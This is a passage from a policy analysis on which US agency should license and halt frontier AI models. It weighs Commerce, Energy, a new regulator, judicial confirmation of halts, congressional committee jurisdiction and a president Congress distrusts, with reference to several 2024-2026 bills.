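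Replacing the NSA with Energy or CAISI would change the expertise but leave the same uncertainty about who was responsible. The problem arose within Commerce alone in June, when BIS barred Fable 5 while CAISI's testers, by Anthropic's account, thought its safeguards extraordinarily strong. A statute could set out in advance how to resolve such disagreements. For example, if the testers reported a serious danger, the release would wait unless the deciding official overruled them in a signed public explanation. If they found no danger, an official who wanted to block the model would have to give the same kind of explanation. The public could then see whose judgement had prevailed. The drawback is that testers would gain something close to a veto, and people who study weapons for a living may be too cautious about a model with large benefits elsewhere.

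A separate body could also investigate after things go wrong. The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Rep. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would look for the causes of major incidents but could not regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. Engineers may therefore speak to it more freely. Because the board would not issue licences, it would also be freer to conclude that the licensing agency made a mistake. It would be somewhat less free to do so if Congress also passed Ted Lieu's bill, because Homeland Security would then hold the shutdown power and the board would be judging its own department.

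### Commerce starts and a new agency takes over

Congress could let Commerce begin at once and require it to hand the work to a new regulator by a fixed date. The government would keep using its export powers and CAISI's testers during the months when a new agency has no staff. The new agency would then inherit rules and pending cases, which is how the NRC was able to start quickly.

Moving licensing from Commerce to a new regulator would create problems. Evaluators who don't know whether their jobs will move may leave for a developer. Companies would hurry their applications to Commerce if they expected the new regulator to be stricter, and wait if they expected it to be more lenient. Commerce's officials would have little reason to fight a lawsuit over a hard decision that the new regulator would have to defend. And if the Senate hadn't confirmed anyone by the transfer date, the work might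 go to an agency with no lawful head. Congress could avoid this by leaving the powers with Commerce until the new regulator had a head and a minimum number of evaluators, but opponents could then keep the work at Commerce indefinitely by blocking the nominee.

S. 2938 would have Energy advise Congress on a permanent home 360 days after enactment, which would be 24 February 2028 in this example. If the transfer were planned for the end of that month, Congress would have only five days to read the advice.

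Americans for Responsible Innovation argues instead that the government must do the first assessments, because there is no independent market for them yet, and could gradually hand the work to approved private firms if a healthy market developed. The government would always keep the power to act when those firms failed. This order is better than the FRONTIER Act's, in which the duty to hire a licensed auditor doesn't begin until Commerce has licensed one. But the government would need people who can recognize a failure to make much use of that power. Private firms doing the assessments would also hire the government's evaluators, so Congress would have to pay for a permanent core of testers who kept examining some models themselves.

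### A court confirms a halt

Under Supreme Court rulings, judges are the only officials in any of these designs whom the president can't dismiss. Requiring a judge to confirm a halt would therefore protect an unpopular company better than any clause about commissioners. If a court had to rule within a week, an order that the government couldn't support would last at most seven days, compared with up to 45 for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. That deadline would have forced the government to defend its June letter while Fable 5 was still offline.

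Judges don't know how to test a model, though, and would have to rely on someone who does. They also tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when the evidence is secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on requests for secret surveillance, usually hears only from the government and has approved the great majority of its requests. To avoid the same pattern, a court for AI halts would need to hear from developers' lawyers with security clearances, or at least have its own expert with one.

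Court review could also blur responsibility. A Secretary who expected a judge to correct mistakes might issue weaker orders, and a judge who feared causing a disaster might confirm them anyway. Congress could limit this by asking the court a narrow question, such as whether the test results support the Secretary's claim of a specific danger. The Secretary would then remain answerable for deciding that the danger justified a halt.

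### The committees that would oversee the agency

Congressional committees hold hearings on agencies, write the laws that govern them and question their nominees, so members gain influence when an agency they oversee gets new work.

| Bill | Who would get the work | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Commerce | Senate Commerce |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Energy | Senate Commerce |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | New department | Senate Commerce; House Oversight |
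| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Commerce | House Energy and Commerce; House Science |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | Commerce and the NSA | House Energy and Commerce; House Intelligence |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Homeland Security | House Homeland Security |

In the Senate, the same committee received bills for all three homes. Senate rules send a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, and the Senate treats AI as commerce and technology. A bill to put licensing in the Energy Department therefore starts in a committee that doesn't oversee the department's laboratories, and the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which does, has no formal role. Senators who prefer Energy could avoid this by focusing the bill on the laboratories or by attaching it to another bill on the Senate floor.

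In the House, the choice of agency affects which committee considers a licensing bill. A bill can also go to several committees at once, each considering the parts within its jurisdiction, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows for the FRONTIER Act. A mixed design is likely to involve more committees, each of which can delay it. The House Homeland Security Committee announced four bills on AI and cyberthreats, all centred on its own department or on CISA. This could reflect its members' familiarity with CISA or a desire to oversee more.

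A new committee could reduce this competition, and in late 2026 senators disagreed about whether to create one. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee, which would focus on one subject and work alongside the existing committees. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for leadership of the Senate Democrats, wanted a joint committee with members from both chambers. He said it would not take over the existing committees' legislative work, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

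Other senators were doubtful about a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and others "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report. Bernie Sanders, whose own bill would create a new department, didn't immediately endorse the committee. Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December without saying whether he supported it. His spokeswoman had said he was planning the AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, so he will probably leave AI to their committees.

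A committee without the power to write laws could hold useful hearings but couldn't settle which agency licenses AI. Congress let the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy send its own bills to both chambers, which ended the quarrels over jurisdiction and gave a few members great influence over the Atomic Energy Commission. An AI committee with the same power might press for faster approvals, as the joint committee pressed for reactors, or for no approvals at all, depending on its members.

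Either department could get the licensing duty but no funds for it, because the members of Congress who assign the work mostly don't decide its funding. The appropriations subcommittee that funds Commerce also funds the Justice Department and NASA, while Energy competes for money with dams and waterways.

### A president Congress distrusts

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. To override a veto, they would need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Otherwise they need Trump's signature, and he is unlikely to sign a bill that takes away his control of the agency. Any statute passed in 2027 will therefore probably leave the first decisions to his appointees.

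Some Democrats have good reason to hesitate before giving those appointees more power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that House Democrats are already investigating Lutnick, and that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has promised to pursue the evasion of chip controls in the new Congress. In 2027 Commerce will be answering questions from members who would have to vote to expand its powers.

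Choosing another home would do little about this distrust, because the same president could probably dismiss whoever ran it. Democrats could instead limit what an appointee can do alone by writing specific tests into the law, requiring publication of the results, letting state attorneys general enforce the law and having a judge review halts. They should also decide whether they worry more about a president misusing the power to approve models to help a friendly company, or the power to halt them to punish a hostile one. Publishing test results guards against both abuses, but a rule that automatically approves a model when the regulator delays guards only against the second.

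Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would give the largest decisions to Congress instead of the executive branch. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and to approve it again every 10 years, Broadband Breakfast reports. But a charter passed as a law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Companies would also need to lobby only Congress, where many members depend on campaign donations.

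Congress can act on a smaller scale without a new regulator. Wiblin expects the parties to bargain over annual spending and defence bills, because these are hard for a president to veto. He also suggests making company staff say under oath which models they are training and with how much computation. With a subpoena, a committee could get much of the information a licensing agency would collect within a few weeks, whereas the agency would first need a statute and a reporting system. The committee would get it only once, though, and only from the companies it asked.

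Van Hollen also supported a change to Senate rules proposed by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican. It would bring bipartisan bills from committee to a quick vote if two-thirds of senators were prepared to pass them. Any AI bill that used this route would already have about enough support in the Senate to survive a veto. The rule would also make a committee's approval matter more, and so give the Senate Commerce Committee more influence over where AI licensing is housed.

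On the CFPB's timetable, a regulator created in March 2027 would announce its first case about five weeks after Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Democrats who distrust Trump may like that delay, but new models would reach the public unreviewed in the meantime, and those Democrats might distrust the next president too.
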